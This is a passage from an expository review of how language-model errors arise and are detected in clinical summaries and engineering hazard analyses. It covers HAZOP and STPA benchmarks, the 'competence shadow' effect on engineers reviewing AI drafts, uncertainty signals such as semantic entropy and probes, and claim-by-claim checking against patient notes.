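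The studies of records don't fill this gap. Asgari and colleagues, Kornblith and the Stanford physicians all graded the harm an error could do if someone acted on it, rather than counting injured patients. A low average grade can also hide the few errors that could do the most harm.

In 2025, the clinic chain Penda Health and OpenAI tested an assistant based on GPT-4o across 39,849 patient visits in Nairobi, in one of the few large studies to follow patients afterwards. Independent physicians judged that clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the assistant did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Even a study of this size provides little evidence about rare injuries. If the assistant had caused one serious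 injury in every 10,000 visits where clinicians used it, the study would have included about two, too few to distinguish from the injuries that happen anyway.

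## Errors in engineering hazard analysis

Engineers use *hazard analysis*, a systematic search for ways a system could injure someone, because a car or a chemical plant ought to be safe before anyone uses it. Diemert and Weber point out in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023) that all the methods involve some brainstorming, so the result depends on how experienced, attentive and imaginative the analysts are. A language model can suggest dozens of hazards in minutes, but it is hard to tell which ones it has left out.

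### HAZOP and STPA

Take a water heater with a tank, an inflow valve, a heating element, a thermometer and a controller.

A *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP) is a method from the process industries in which a team examines a design part by part. The team combines each quantity, such as flow or pressure, with guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to find deviations from normal operation. For the inlet pipe, one deviation is "no flow". The team records its causes (the valve sticks shut), its consequences (no cold water enters and the tank overheats), the existing safeguards (the controller's thermometer) and any recommendations (a separate cut-out switch). Liang and Sin (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, describe the work as highly labour-intensive.

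*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which grew out of engineer Nancy Leveson's work on accidents, focuses on how a system is controlled. It is suited to analyzing accidents in which all the components work as designed but interact badly. Engineers first name the losses they want to prevent, such as a scalded user, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as water leaving the tank above 90°C. They then draw a diagram of what controls what, and look for *unsafe control actions* by considering each command in four ways.

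| The controller... | Example: the command to heat |
|---|---|
| does not give the command | The water stays cold, which scalds nobody |
| gives the command | The water is already at its maximum temperature |
| gives it too early, too late or out of order | The element starts before the inflow valve opens |
| stops it too soon or continues it too long | The element stays on after the water is hot enough |

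Each unsafe action leads to a design constraint. For example, the controller must never heat water that is already at its maximum temperature.

### Why a missing hazard leaves no trace

Omissions in a hazard analysis are hard to find because there is no source document to check it against, whereas a reviewer can compare a medical summary with the original notes. For example, if nobody considers that a heater's valve could stick shut, the worksheet will be missing a row but look just as complete. The designers then don't add a cut-out switch, and the testers never try the heater with the valve shut.

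Comparing the worksheet with another team's is only a partial remedy. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, observes that five experienced engineers will break down the same system in five different ways, so a difference between two analyses does not prove that either is wrong. Accidents eventually reveal some of the gaps, but companies tend to keep their incident records private. Alexander of the University of York notes in *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens* (2026) that the worksheet also does not show how hard its authors looked.

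### Tests of ChatGPT and its contemporaries

In *Using ChatGPT to do STPA*, Thomas (2024) had heard of engineering teams using ChatGPT to analyse safety-critical systems but found no careful studies of its strengths and limits.

In an early study, Diemert and Weber described three increasingly complex water heaters to the January 2023 version of ChatGPT and asked it 78 questions, such as whether giving a command too early could make the water exceed 90°C. Both were experienced in STPA, and they judged every word of the replies. Of the 78 replies, 50 (64%) contained something correct and useful and 46 (59%) contained something incorrect, so at least 18 contained both. The share of incorrect words rose from 11% for the simplest heater to 36% for the most complex, which was still far simpler than most industrial systems.

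In one reply, ChatGPT correctly answered that opening the inflow valve too early would not overheat the water. But it wrongly explained that the valve "does not affect the temperature of the water flowing out", when incoming water cools the tank. An engineer who accepted this explanation would have no reason to consider what happens if the valve stays shut.

The researchers found that even wrong explanations sometimes gave them new ideas. This is a benefit of having the model explain its answers, though the researchers were two experts who examined every word.

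Lee, Park and colleagues gave four models a harder task in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026). GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini each had to produce complete HAZOP worksheets from a diagram of a plant's pipes and instruments. All four scored above 86% for similarity to an expert's worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. As in Du and colleagues' experiment with hospital documents, a high similarity score hid serious errors. The models also proposed mostly procedural safeguards, which depend on people following instructions. Llama's worksheets cost about one cent each, so the cost of the method lies almost entirely in sorting the valid scenarios from the rest. (Siddique attributes this study to "Qi et al.")

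In 2024 Charalampidou, Zeleskidis and Dokas tested ChatGPT-4 on STPA. According to Siddique, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions it generated. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, applied STPA with ChatGPT to an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. They found ChatGPT inadequate by itself, but thought that carefully designed collaboration with it might outperform human experts. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found that ChatGPT and Gemini, used alone, quickly produced a great deal of information but showed little sign of the systems thinking that STPA requires.

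These results mostly concern the quality of what the models wrote. Diemert and Weber supplied the possible causes themselves and asked ChatGPT to judge them, so they did not test whether it would have listed those causes on its own. Half of ChatGPT-4's list needed correction, but that does not show how many unsafe actions were missing from it.

### Tests published in 2026

Software can stop a model from silently skipping a type of unsafe control action. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a program that creates four blank entries for every command, one for each type. The model must either fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. But the program creates no entries for a command that neither the engineer nor the model lists.

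The program used five models from 2024 or 2025 to analyze an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. The longer lists may contain more real dangers or just more padding. Either way, a company that used only GPT-4o could not tell from its output that another model could list four times as many.

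*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on the car industry's version of hazard analysis. Under the ISO 26262 standard, engineers describe a hazardous event and rate its severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how easily the driver or others can avoid harm). A fixed table turns the three ratings into a risk class. Class QM requires only ordinary quality management, while classes A to D require increasingly strict safety measures.

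The researchers collected 3,000 cases from industrial projects, all about a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't, and tested the models on 1,000 of them. They gave each model three worked examples, either alone or with an instruction to reason step by step. The main score, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare risk classes the same weight as common ones. GPT-5.5 did best, scoring 0.261 and putting 41.5% of cases in the right class. A few simple rules based on speed, distance and the type of road user scored 0.171, higher than five of the 18 combinations of model and instruction.

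The most dangerous mistake is to rate a case QM when engineers had rated it A, B or C, because the special safety measures are then dropped. The models did this in 14.9% of such cases with the examples alone and in 41.0% when they had to reason step by step. An engineer who asks for the reasoning to check it may therefore get a worse rating and a longer argument for it.

The written descriptions of hazards looked much better. The models nearly always identified who was at risk, and Wu and colleagues call the narratives plausible. Yet no model scored above 0.2 out of 1 for matching the experts' account of how the event unfolds. In one case the expert described a car on a downhill road hitting a vehicle 33 metres ahead, while the model described "a straight urban road" and mentioned neither the slope nor the distance. The published scenario gives the distance but not the slope, so part of the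 low score may come from details the model never received.

Human engineers also disagree sometimes. Two reviewers agreed on about 90% of the benchmark's annotations, though they were checking existing analyses, which makes agreement easier than starting from nothing. The test also covers only one malfunction, and developers have released stronger models since. Siddique cites another benchmark, Dokas's *From hallucinations to hazards* (2026), as evidence that performance varies considerably between categories of hazard. An average score may therefore hide a category in which a model misses most of the important hazards.

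### The competence shadow

Engineers who review a model's incomplete list of hazards can add what is missing, but Siddique argues that seeing the list makes them less likely to do so. Siddique calls this narrowing of their thinking the *competence shadow* and attributes it to four causes.

*Scope framing* means the draft sets the categories people think in. Siddique's example is a robot that cares for old people at home. A model trained on general robotics might list mechanical failures and collisions, and the engineers would then think of more of these rather than of how a person with dementia might respond to a warning light.

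Engineers spend most of their time checking the draft rather than looking for hazards it omits, because checking has a clear end and visible progress, while a search for missing hazards may find nothing. This resembles automation bias.

*Confidence asymmetry* affects how engineers treat the hazards they find themselves. A hazard that the AI also listed seems confirmed, but engineers may doubt and drop one that the AI did not list.

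The last cause is *time compression*. Managers see a draft appear in minutes and cut the time for the analysis. Because the finished document has no visible gaps, they may cut it again on the next project.

For each cause, Siddique gives the fraction of an engineer's normal ability to find new hazards that remains: 0.8 for framing, 0.3 for attention, 0.7 for confidence and 0.6 for time. Their product is about 0.10, so an engineer who would normally find 85% of the hazards would find fewer than 9% of those the AI had missed.

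Nobody has measured these numbers in safety engineering. Siddique presents them as plausible illustrations informed by research into automation bias and AI-assisted office work. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) used a language model to propose accident scenarios and similarly warned that such help can skew which scenarios people consider.

### Four ways of dividing the work

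How strong the shadow is depends on who works first and what they see. Siddique compares four arrangements:

- **AI first.** The AI drafts the analysis and engineers review it. All four causes apply.
- **Independent.** The engineers and the AI each analyse the system without seeing the other's work, and a lead analyst merges the results.
- **Support only.** Engineers do the analysis, and the AI handles formatting, templates and cross-references to standards.
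- **Engineer first.** Engineers complete their own analysis, then ask the AI what they have missed.

Let h be the share of hazards that an engineer finds alone, a the share that the AI finds, k the number of engineers and r the share of their ability that survives the shadow. When the AI goes first, the expected share found is

Q = a + (1 − a) × [1 − (1 − r × h)ᵏ]

The AI's finds come first, and the engineers then have a reduced chance of catching each hazard it missed. For independent work, the formula is

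Q = 1 − ρ × s − (1 − ρ) × (1 − h)ᵏ × (1 − a)

where ρ (rho) expresses how far people's and the AI's misses coincide, and s is the probability of a shared blind spot.

Siddique sets h at 0.85, a at 0.65, ρ at 0.3 and s at 0.4. With one engineer, the AI-first arrangement finds 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85, or 68% of the hazards, and independent work finds 1 − 0.12 − 0.7 × 0.15 × 0.35, or 84%. Siddique's other formulas give 84% for support only and 90% for engineer first, also with one engineer. Siddique compares 68% for AI-first with 88% for independent work, but the first figure assumes one engineer and the second assumes three. With three engineers in each arrangement, AI-first finds 73% and independent work finds 88%.

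The model has a flaw that affects this ranking. It gives 85% for one engineer working alone but 84% when that engineer's list is merged with the AI's, and merging lists can't lower the total. The drop occurs because Siddique subtracts shared blind spots from the independent arrangement but not from the engineer working alone. Without that subtraction, independent work finds 95% and ranks first, so the formulas can't show which of the three alternatives to having the AI go first is best.

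The case against AI first doesn't depend on this flaw, but it depends almost entirely on r. If the draft had no effect on the engineer (r = 1), AI first would also find 95%. To do at least as well as the engineer alone, it needs

r ≥ (h − a) / (h × (1 − a))

With Siddique's values for h and a, that is 0.67. So a draft from the AI improves the analysis if engineers keep more than two thirds of their ability to find what it missed, and makes the analysis worse if they keep less. At Siddique's value of 0.10, the AI would have to find about 84% of the hazards by itself to make up for the loss. (Siddique gives 74%, which does not follow from the formula.)

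A value of 0.10 seems too pessimistic, partly because it implies that an engineer with 30% of the time finds only 30% as much, although people usually notice the obvious hazards first. The mammography experiment by Yan Chen's team offers a rough comparison from real behaviour. When the tool had missed a cancer, readers' detection rate was 39%, against their usual 71%, a ratio of about 0.55. With that value, the AI-first approach finds 81% of the hazards, slightly fewer than the engineer alone. But marking a scan is quite different from imagining how a machine might fail, and the comparison leaves out any pressure from managers.

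### A longer list in less time

The benefit engineers hope for is also plausible. A sufficiently complete list of hazards often takes expert workshops and several rounds of review. *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IIS, describes this as a potential bottleneck. A model can cover the routine combinations of guide words that people find tedious, and may list a failure from an industry where nobody on the team has worked. For a small company that would otherwise do a hasty analysis, even a flawed draft could be an improvement. In the formulas, the AI's contribution is more valuable when h is low.

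The model may save less time than it seems to, because people have to review whatever it writes. Reviewing 183 unsafe control actions at five minutes each takes more than 15 hours. Siddique mentions suppliers who promise to cut certification effort by 60% to 80%, but a company could achieve such a cut by reviewing less. A false hazard wastes some of an engineer's time, but a missed hazard is more serious because it can injure people for as long as the product is in use.

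*Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (Broccia, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports the controlled experiment closest to hazard analysis. In it, 34 computer engineering students inspected the written requirements for two simple video games, with ChatGPT's help for one game and without it for the other. They looked for warning signs such as vague pronouns and contradictory numbers. With ChatGPT, they detected the problems less accurately and saved no significant amount of time. The result shows that help from a capable model can make an inspection worse, but it may not apply to experienced engineers looking for dangers in a machine, because the participants were novices looking for flaws in a text.

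On this evidence, it is safer for engineers to finish their own list before they see the AI's. They still get the AI's extra suggestions, and lose mainly the time a ready-made draft might have saved.

### An experiment with engineering teams

Siddique calls for controlled studies of the four arrangements. The most useful quantity to measure would be r, and measuring it requires hazards that are known to be missing from the AI's draft.

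Researchers could choose a system that has been in service for years and whose manufacturer will share unpublished accident and near-miss records. Published accidents would be unsuitable because they might be in the model's training data. The reference list would combine the hazards in those records with every valid hazard that any team found. Independent engineers would judge the validity and severity of each proposed hazard without knowing which team proposed it. The list would still omit some hazards, but the same omissions would apply to every team.

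Teams of working safety engineers would then be randomly assigned to analyse the system under one of four arrangements: without AI, starting from the AI's draft, independently of the AI, or before asking the AI for gaps. These teams would all have the same number of hours. A further AI-first group would get only 60% of that time, to separate the effect of the draft from the effect of a shorter schedule. Each team should work under only one arrangement. In the experiment by Broccia and colleagues, students who started with ChatGPT improved less in the second session, and a similar carry-over here would make the arrangements harder to compare.

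Researchers would estimate r from the hazards missing from the AI's draft, dividing the share that AI-first teams found by the share that teams without AI found. If r is near 0.10, a few teams in each group would be enough to show it, but distinguishing 0.6 from 0.7 would take many more. The value r has to reach is 0.67 if the AI model finds 65% of the hazards by itself, and 0.29 if it finds 80%. If AI-first teams fell short of that value, or reached it only by finding minor hazards and missing lethal ones, companies should keep the draft from their engineers until the engineers have made their own list.

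## Detecting errors from the model's own uncertainty

Software that flagged the entries most likely to be wrong could save a lot of time for doctors who sign hundreds of summaries and engineers who review long lists of hazards. Training often encourages models to guess, and a guess can show detectable signs. For example, the model may answer differently when asked again, or divide its probability among several words. Researchers use four main signals of this kind.

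| Signal | What the software needs | What it produces | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Several answers to the same question | A number that is 0 when all the answers mean the same | Ten or so more answers, and comparisons between them |
| Token probability | The probabilities the model calculated while writing | A probability for each token | Almost none |
| Stated confidence | A request that the model rate its answer | A figure such as 90 out of 100 | A few tokens, or one short reply |
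| Probe | The model's internal activity, and many past outputs marked right or wrong | An estimated probability of error | Almost none once trained |

None of them compares the answer with the facts.

### Semantic entropy

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) is about detecting answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random choice of tokens. For example, when a model was repeatedly asked the same question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one.

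The method has three steps. The software first asks the model the same question several times (ten, in most of their experiments). It then groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that neither could be true without the other, and a language model makes this judgment. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. Finally, the software calculates how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

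SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

P(c) is the probability of group c, and the sum runs over all the groups. The original version calculates P(c) from the model's token probabilities. A simpler version estimates P(c) as the share of answers in group c, which works about as well and needs only the answers.

Suppose a doctor asks for the daily dose of a drug, and the ten answers split into five for 5 mg, three for 10 mg and two for 20 mg. The semantic entropy is

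−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 = 1.03

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Ten different answers would give the maximum entropy, ln 10, or 2.30 nats. But if the right dose is 5 mg and all ten answers are 50 mg, the answers form one group with a probability of 1. Since ln 1 is 0, the entropy is 0, the same as for ten correct answers.

Detectors are usually scored by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Over 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, while ordinary entropy, which treats every wording as a separate answer, averaged 0.69. These tests used early models such as Llama 2, but *Mind the Gap* (2025)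 compared several methods on clinical questions and also found semantic entropy the strongest overall, even with small models.

Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, tested discrete semantic entropy on 706 questions about medical images. They asked each question 15 times and withheld the answer if the entropy was above 0.3. Because they used base-10 logarithms, this limit equals 0.69 nats, which is loose enough to pass a question whose answers split nine to six between two meanings.

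| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right, of all questions | 51.7% | 54.8% |
| Questions that passed the filter | 334 | 499 |
| Right, of those that passed | 76.3% | 68.3% |
| Wrong answers that passed | 79 of 341 | 158 of 319 |

(The last row follows from the study's other figures. Its abstract gives 63.8% for GPT-4.1 after filtering, but the results for the two sets of questions add up to 68.3%.)

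Filtering out inconsistent answers improved accuracy for both models, but half of GPT-4.1's wrong answers still passed. GPT-4.1, the newer model, varied its answers less, even when they were wrong. The hardest questions asked what was abnormal in the image. GPT-4.1 answered 31 of these 125 questions consistently enough to pass, and only three of those answers were right.

The filter cost about $0.72 and took six seconds per question with GPT-4o. Most of the cost came from the 210 comparisons between answers (15 × 14).

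Longer texts are harder to compare because two accurate summaries can include different facts. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split biographies into single claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and the software measured how much the answers varied. This worked better than asking the model whether the claim was true. In a later test, *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) reported an AUROC of only 0.60 for a version of semantic entropy on long medical answers from Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 0.81 on trivia questions.

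The method suits summaries of patients' notes even less well, because there is no question to answer. *Reverse Probing* (2026) adapted it by having a model explain each sentence of a summary ten times and measuring how much the explanations differed. But a model could explain "Drug allergy: amoxicillin" the same way ten times even if nothing in the notes supports it.

### Token probabilities

In the example at the start, the model gave "allergy" a probability of 0.5 and "reaction" 0.4. Software with access to these probabilities might highlight the word for the doctor.

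Token probabilities work best for detecting errors when a single token is the whole answer, as in a multiple-choice exam. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 2,522 questions from the American medical licensing exam and recorded the probability of the letter each model chose. The AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones by this probability ranged from 0.70 for GPT-3.5 to 0.87 for GPT-4o. At the best threshold, roughly seven in ten of GPT-4o's answers were above it, and 98% of those were right, compared with 66% of the answers below it. The researchers picked the threshold using the same questions, so it would probably separate right answers from wrong ones slightly less well on new questions.

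In ordinary prose, a low probability often means only that there are several ways to say the same thing. The model might split the probability between "Drug allergy" and "Medication allergy", which makes no difference to the patient. A high probability doesn't guarantee that the output is correct, either. *PARALLAX* (2026), a re-examination of hallucination detectors, found AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.51 for token probabilities on two common test sets, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

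Token probabilities can also be misleading with reasoning models. Such a model writes out its argument before its final answer, so it may give the last token a probability near 1 even when the argument is weak. Some companies also don't release token probabilities, so Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave Claude and Gemini out of their study.

### Confidence stated in words

Any user can ask a chatbot how sure it is of an answer. When Bentegeac and colleagues did this, every model's typical rating was between 90 and 100 out of 100, whether the answer was right or wrong. The ratings had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.70 for detecting errors.

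Newer models do better on one measure. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, put 2,000 medical exam questions to six models and tested their *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and how often the model is right. They sorted each model's answers into bins by stated confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

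ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

If a model is right on 80% of the answers it rates at 90% confidence, that confidence bin has a gap of 0.10. A perfectly calibrated model has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
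| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Calibration also varied by subject. The average error was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. Some of that difference may be due to chance, since each specialty had only 100 questions, but a single figure for all of medicine could hide weak areas.

A model's confidence ratings can be well calibrated and still be useless for finding errors. If a model rates its confidence in every answer at 90% and is right 90% of the time, its ECE is 0, but the ratings don't show which answers are wrong. So Boie and colleagues' fairly good result for GPT-5 is compatible with *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions*, which found no significant relationship between ChatGPT-5's stated confidence and whether it was right. Different measures of calibration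 can also rank models differently. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a test on diseases of the mouth, Gemini was better calibrated than Claude by ECE but worse by the Brier score, another standard measure.

A model's confidence can be a poor guide to its errors, even in diagnoses where a wrong answer could kill. Akar, Kokulu and Sert (2026), in *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, gave two models heart tracings from 36 patients and asked whether an artery was blocked. Gemini 3 Pro's confidence averaged 93.9% when it was right and 92.7% when it was wrong, and ChatGPT 5.2's averaged 75.1% and 72.7%. Gemini read each tracing five times, and its majority answer was right only 56% of the time.

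Both models often changed their answers between those five readings. Repeating the question therefore revealed uncertainty that the stated figures did not show, which is a good reason to prefer repetition when the extra queries are acceptable.

Training can make a model's stated confidence more reliable, but not yet on every kind of question. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) tried to improve calibration in two small models that answer questions about medical images. Their stated confidence still could not separate right answers from wrong ones on questions that needed several steps of clinical reasoning. Stated confidence may be even less useful to patients. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, the strongest correlation between a model's rating of its answers and their accuracy was 0.124, and Grok gave 69% of its answers the top rating.

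### Probes

Researchers can also train a probe, like those that separated true from false statements, to predict from a model's internal activity whether its output is wrong. At a chosen layer, that activity is a list of several thousand numbers, h. A simple probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant and σ is the S-shaped function that does the conversion. The weights come from training on outputs that someone has marked as right or wrong.

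Most of the expense of training a probe to detect errors is in marking the errors in the training answers. Obeso and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web to check the names, dates, citations and similar details in models' long answers. They used about 25,000 marked answers to train probes that score each token as the model writes it. On long medical answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.60 for semantic entropy. A more elaborate probe, which also adjusts the model slightly, reached 0.91.

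The researchers nevertheless consider the probes too unreliable for high-stakes use. The better probe caught 71% of the false details when set to flag 10% of the correct ones. They also tried stopping the model whenever a probe's score rose too high, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully this way also eliminated about half of the correct answers. Claude's marking of the details was also imperfect, agreeing with a human checker's on 84% of a small sample.

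These probes mainly detect false details, but many medical errors wrongly connect real ones. For example, a summary might list "Drug allergy: amoxicillin" because a patient developed a rash after taking the drug. If something else caused the rash, the entry is wrong even though it contains no invented name or date. The probes were also trained on facts about the world, not on whether a summary agrees with a patient's notes.

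A probe may fail when the task changes. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, trained probes on questions about company accounts. Moving a probe to a similar set of questions lowered its AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16, and it then usually did worse than simpler signals. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports nearly random performance outside the training data, though Obeso and colleagues' probes did work on mathematics problems without being trained for them. A hospital would be wise to test a probe on its own notes, and again after every change of model. A probe also needs access to the model's internal activity, which companies do not normally give customers.

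### False alarms

A detector with a good AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 summaries are wrong, and a detector flags 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones. Of its 114 flags, 16 are real errors and 98 are false alarms, and it misses the other four errors.

The same detector looks much better on a test where 300 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, an error rate closer to that of many benchmarks.

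| Wrong outputs in 1,000 | Flags | Flags that are real | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 310 | 240 (77%) | 60 |
| 20 | 114 | 16 (14%) | 4 |

Its AUROC is the same in both rows because AUROC does not depend on how common errors are. For this reason, *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends also reporting precision (the share of flags that mark real errors) against recall (the share of errors flagged).

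The detector in this example is also better than most real ones. If the scores for right and wrong outputs follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is about 0.93. On the same assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 0.79, the average for semantic entropy, would catch about nine of the 20 errors with the same 98 false alarms.

Flags still help people decide what to read first. Reading the 114 flagged summaries turns up as many as 16 errors, compared with about two in 114 chosen at random. Wang found a similar advantage with a small model, Qwen3-8B. Reviewing the 20% of answers that the probe rated most suspicious caught 45% of all errors. When the model was asked whether its own answers were true, reviewing the 20% it rated lowest caught 37%.

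Flagging becomes dangerous if staff stop reading the unflagged summaries. In the earlier invented example, also with an error rate of 2%, reviewers who checked every summary caught 90% of the errors, so at that rate they would miss two of these 20. Reviewers who read only the flagged summaries would miss at least four. They would do about a ninth of the reading, and a hospital might find that attractive without noticing that at least twice as many errors now reach patients. If six flags in seven are false, reviewers may also start to dismiss the correct ones.

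### Tests that flatter detectors

To score a detector, researchers first have to establish which answers are wrong. They often do this by counting the words an answer shares with a reference answer, so a correct answer in different words can count as an error. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) instead used a language model's judgments, which matched people's much more closely. With this change, on one set of questions, the AUROC of a detector based on token probabilities fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and that of semantic entropy fell from 0.84 to 0.73. (The paper reports the larger drop as 45.9%, but it divides by the lower score. Measured from the original score, the drop is 31%.) Measuring answer length alone worked about as well as some of the sophisticated methods.

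Wang checked for a similar effect by training a probe on a copy of a model with random weights, which had learned nothing about language or accounting. The probe still scored 0.625, presumably because surface features of the questions partly indicate how hard they are. A probe's score of 0.70 is therefore only modestly better than this baseline.

*PARALLAX* re-ran, with corrected code, several published detectors that use a model's internal activity. Most scored close to chance. Two, DRIFT and SAPLMA, performed well, averaging 0.88 on one test set across twelve models. The approach can therefore work, but a buyer should ask for results on the intended task.

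### Errors made with high certainty

All four signals are best at detecting guesses that change when the question is repeated, but many errors stay the same. Wang asked three models each financial question again eight times and selected the answers that all eight repetitions confirmed. Depending on the model, between 15% and 23% of these unanimous answers were wrong. Semantic entropy would be 0 for all of the unanimous answers, right or wrong.

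Models can also make stable errors on questions they are able to answer correctly. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) describes models that can give the right answer but, when the prompt changes, give a wrong one with high token probability and low semantic entropy. In *HACK* (2025), such high-certainty errors made up 9% to 43% of the hallucinations on questions that the models could answer correctly. More capable models can also be overconfident. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* measured confidence by repeating questions and found it too high in o1, Gemini and two DeepSeek models, which answered many of the problems wrongly.

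Conflicting sources can produce the same effect. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) presents a filter that combines the agreement between three answers, their stability when the question is reworded, and their overlap with the source text. For ten of the test questions, two sources contradicted each other and the right response was to abstain. The filter let seven wrong answers through for both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, because the models consistently answered from one source. An instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient stopped all of them, but also made the models decline one of ten questions they could have answered. The test was tiny and the models are old, but medical records often contain such conflicts, such as an old allergy entry and a later test that ruled the allergy out.

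Probes can catch some stable errors. On the unanimous answers in Wang's study, probes had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.77, compared with 0.55 to 0.62 for the best signal from the models' outputs. The advantage was largest when a model had read the right figures but combined them wrongly, or had mixed up plus and minus. Nguyen and colleagues similarly found models that answered a question despite internal signs that it was unanswerable.

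Errors that come from false associations are harder to detect. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal activity mainly reflects whether a model is recalling something it has learned, not whether what it recalls is true. When a wrong answer came from a strong but misleading association with the subject of the question, the activity resembled the recall of a real fact. Detectors for one model scored between 0.48 and 0.69 on these errors. A model that has learned an outdated dose from thousands of old documents would probably appear as certain, in both its answer and its internal activity, as one that has learned the current dose.

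The false allergy entry may be a stable error too. The models that Du and colleagues tested turned many doubtful findings into definite ones even though the researchers had removed all randomness. A model that does this could well write "Drug allergy: amoxicillin" in ten summaries out of ten.

Uncertainty signals miss omissions because they all attach to something the model wrote, and a missing referral has no token, no stated confidence and no claim to ask about. Software could generate several summaries and look for facts that only some of them include, which might reveal an omission that happens by chance. If every summary leaves out the referral, or every draft of a hazard analysis leaves out the stuck valve, this comparison won't detect the omission.

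## Checking output against sources, rules and other tools

To find the errors and omissions that a model repeats every time, a person or a tool has to compare the model's output with what it should match, such as the patient's notes, a table of safe doses or the physics of a water tank.

### Checking one claim at a time

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, built a claim checker for hospital summaries. It works in four steps:

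1. A language model splits the summary into single claims, each of which is either true or false.
2. The software searches the patient's record, which it has split up in the same way, for up to 50 facts related to each claim.
3. A language model compares the claim with those facts and decides whether they support it, fail to support it or do not address it.
4. The software flags the claims that fail and gives a reason, so that a person or a program can correct or remove them.

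Suppose a model turns the notes about the rash into this summary: "The patient developed a rash on day three of amoxicillin. The rash was an allergic reaction to the drug. The patient's face was also swollen."

| Claim | Closest evidence in the notes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The patient took amoxicillin | "Rash on day three of amoxicillin" | Supported |
| A rash appeared on day three | The same line | Supported |
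| The rash was an allergic reaction to amoxicillin | "Possible drug reaction; viral rash not excluded" | Not supported (a distortion) |
| The patient's face was swollen | None | Not addressed (an invention) |

The checker catches the distortion and the invention. If it deletes both sentences, only the summary's first sentence remains, and the summary gets a perfect score. But the family doctor still does not learn that the hospital wanted an allergy test, because a check that starts from the summary does not detect that the referral was left out. The deletion also removes the only sentence about the cause of the rash, so it would have been better to change "allergic reaction" to "possible drug reaction".

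To find omissions, the check has to run from the notes to the summary as well.

| Fact in the notes | In the shortened summary? |
|---|---|
| Rash on day three of amoxicillin | Yes |
| Possible drug reaction | No |
| Viral rash not excluded | No |
| Refer for allergy testing | No |

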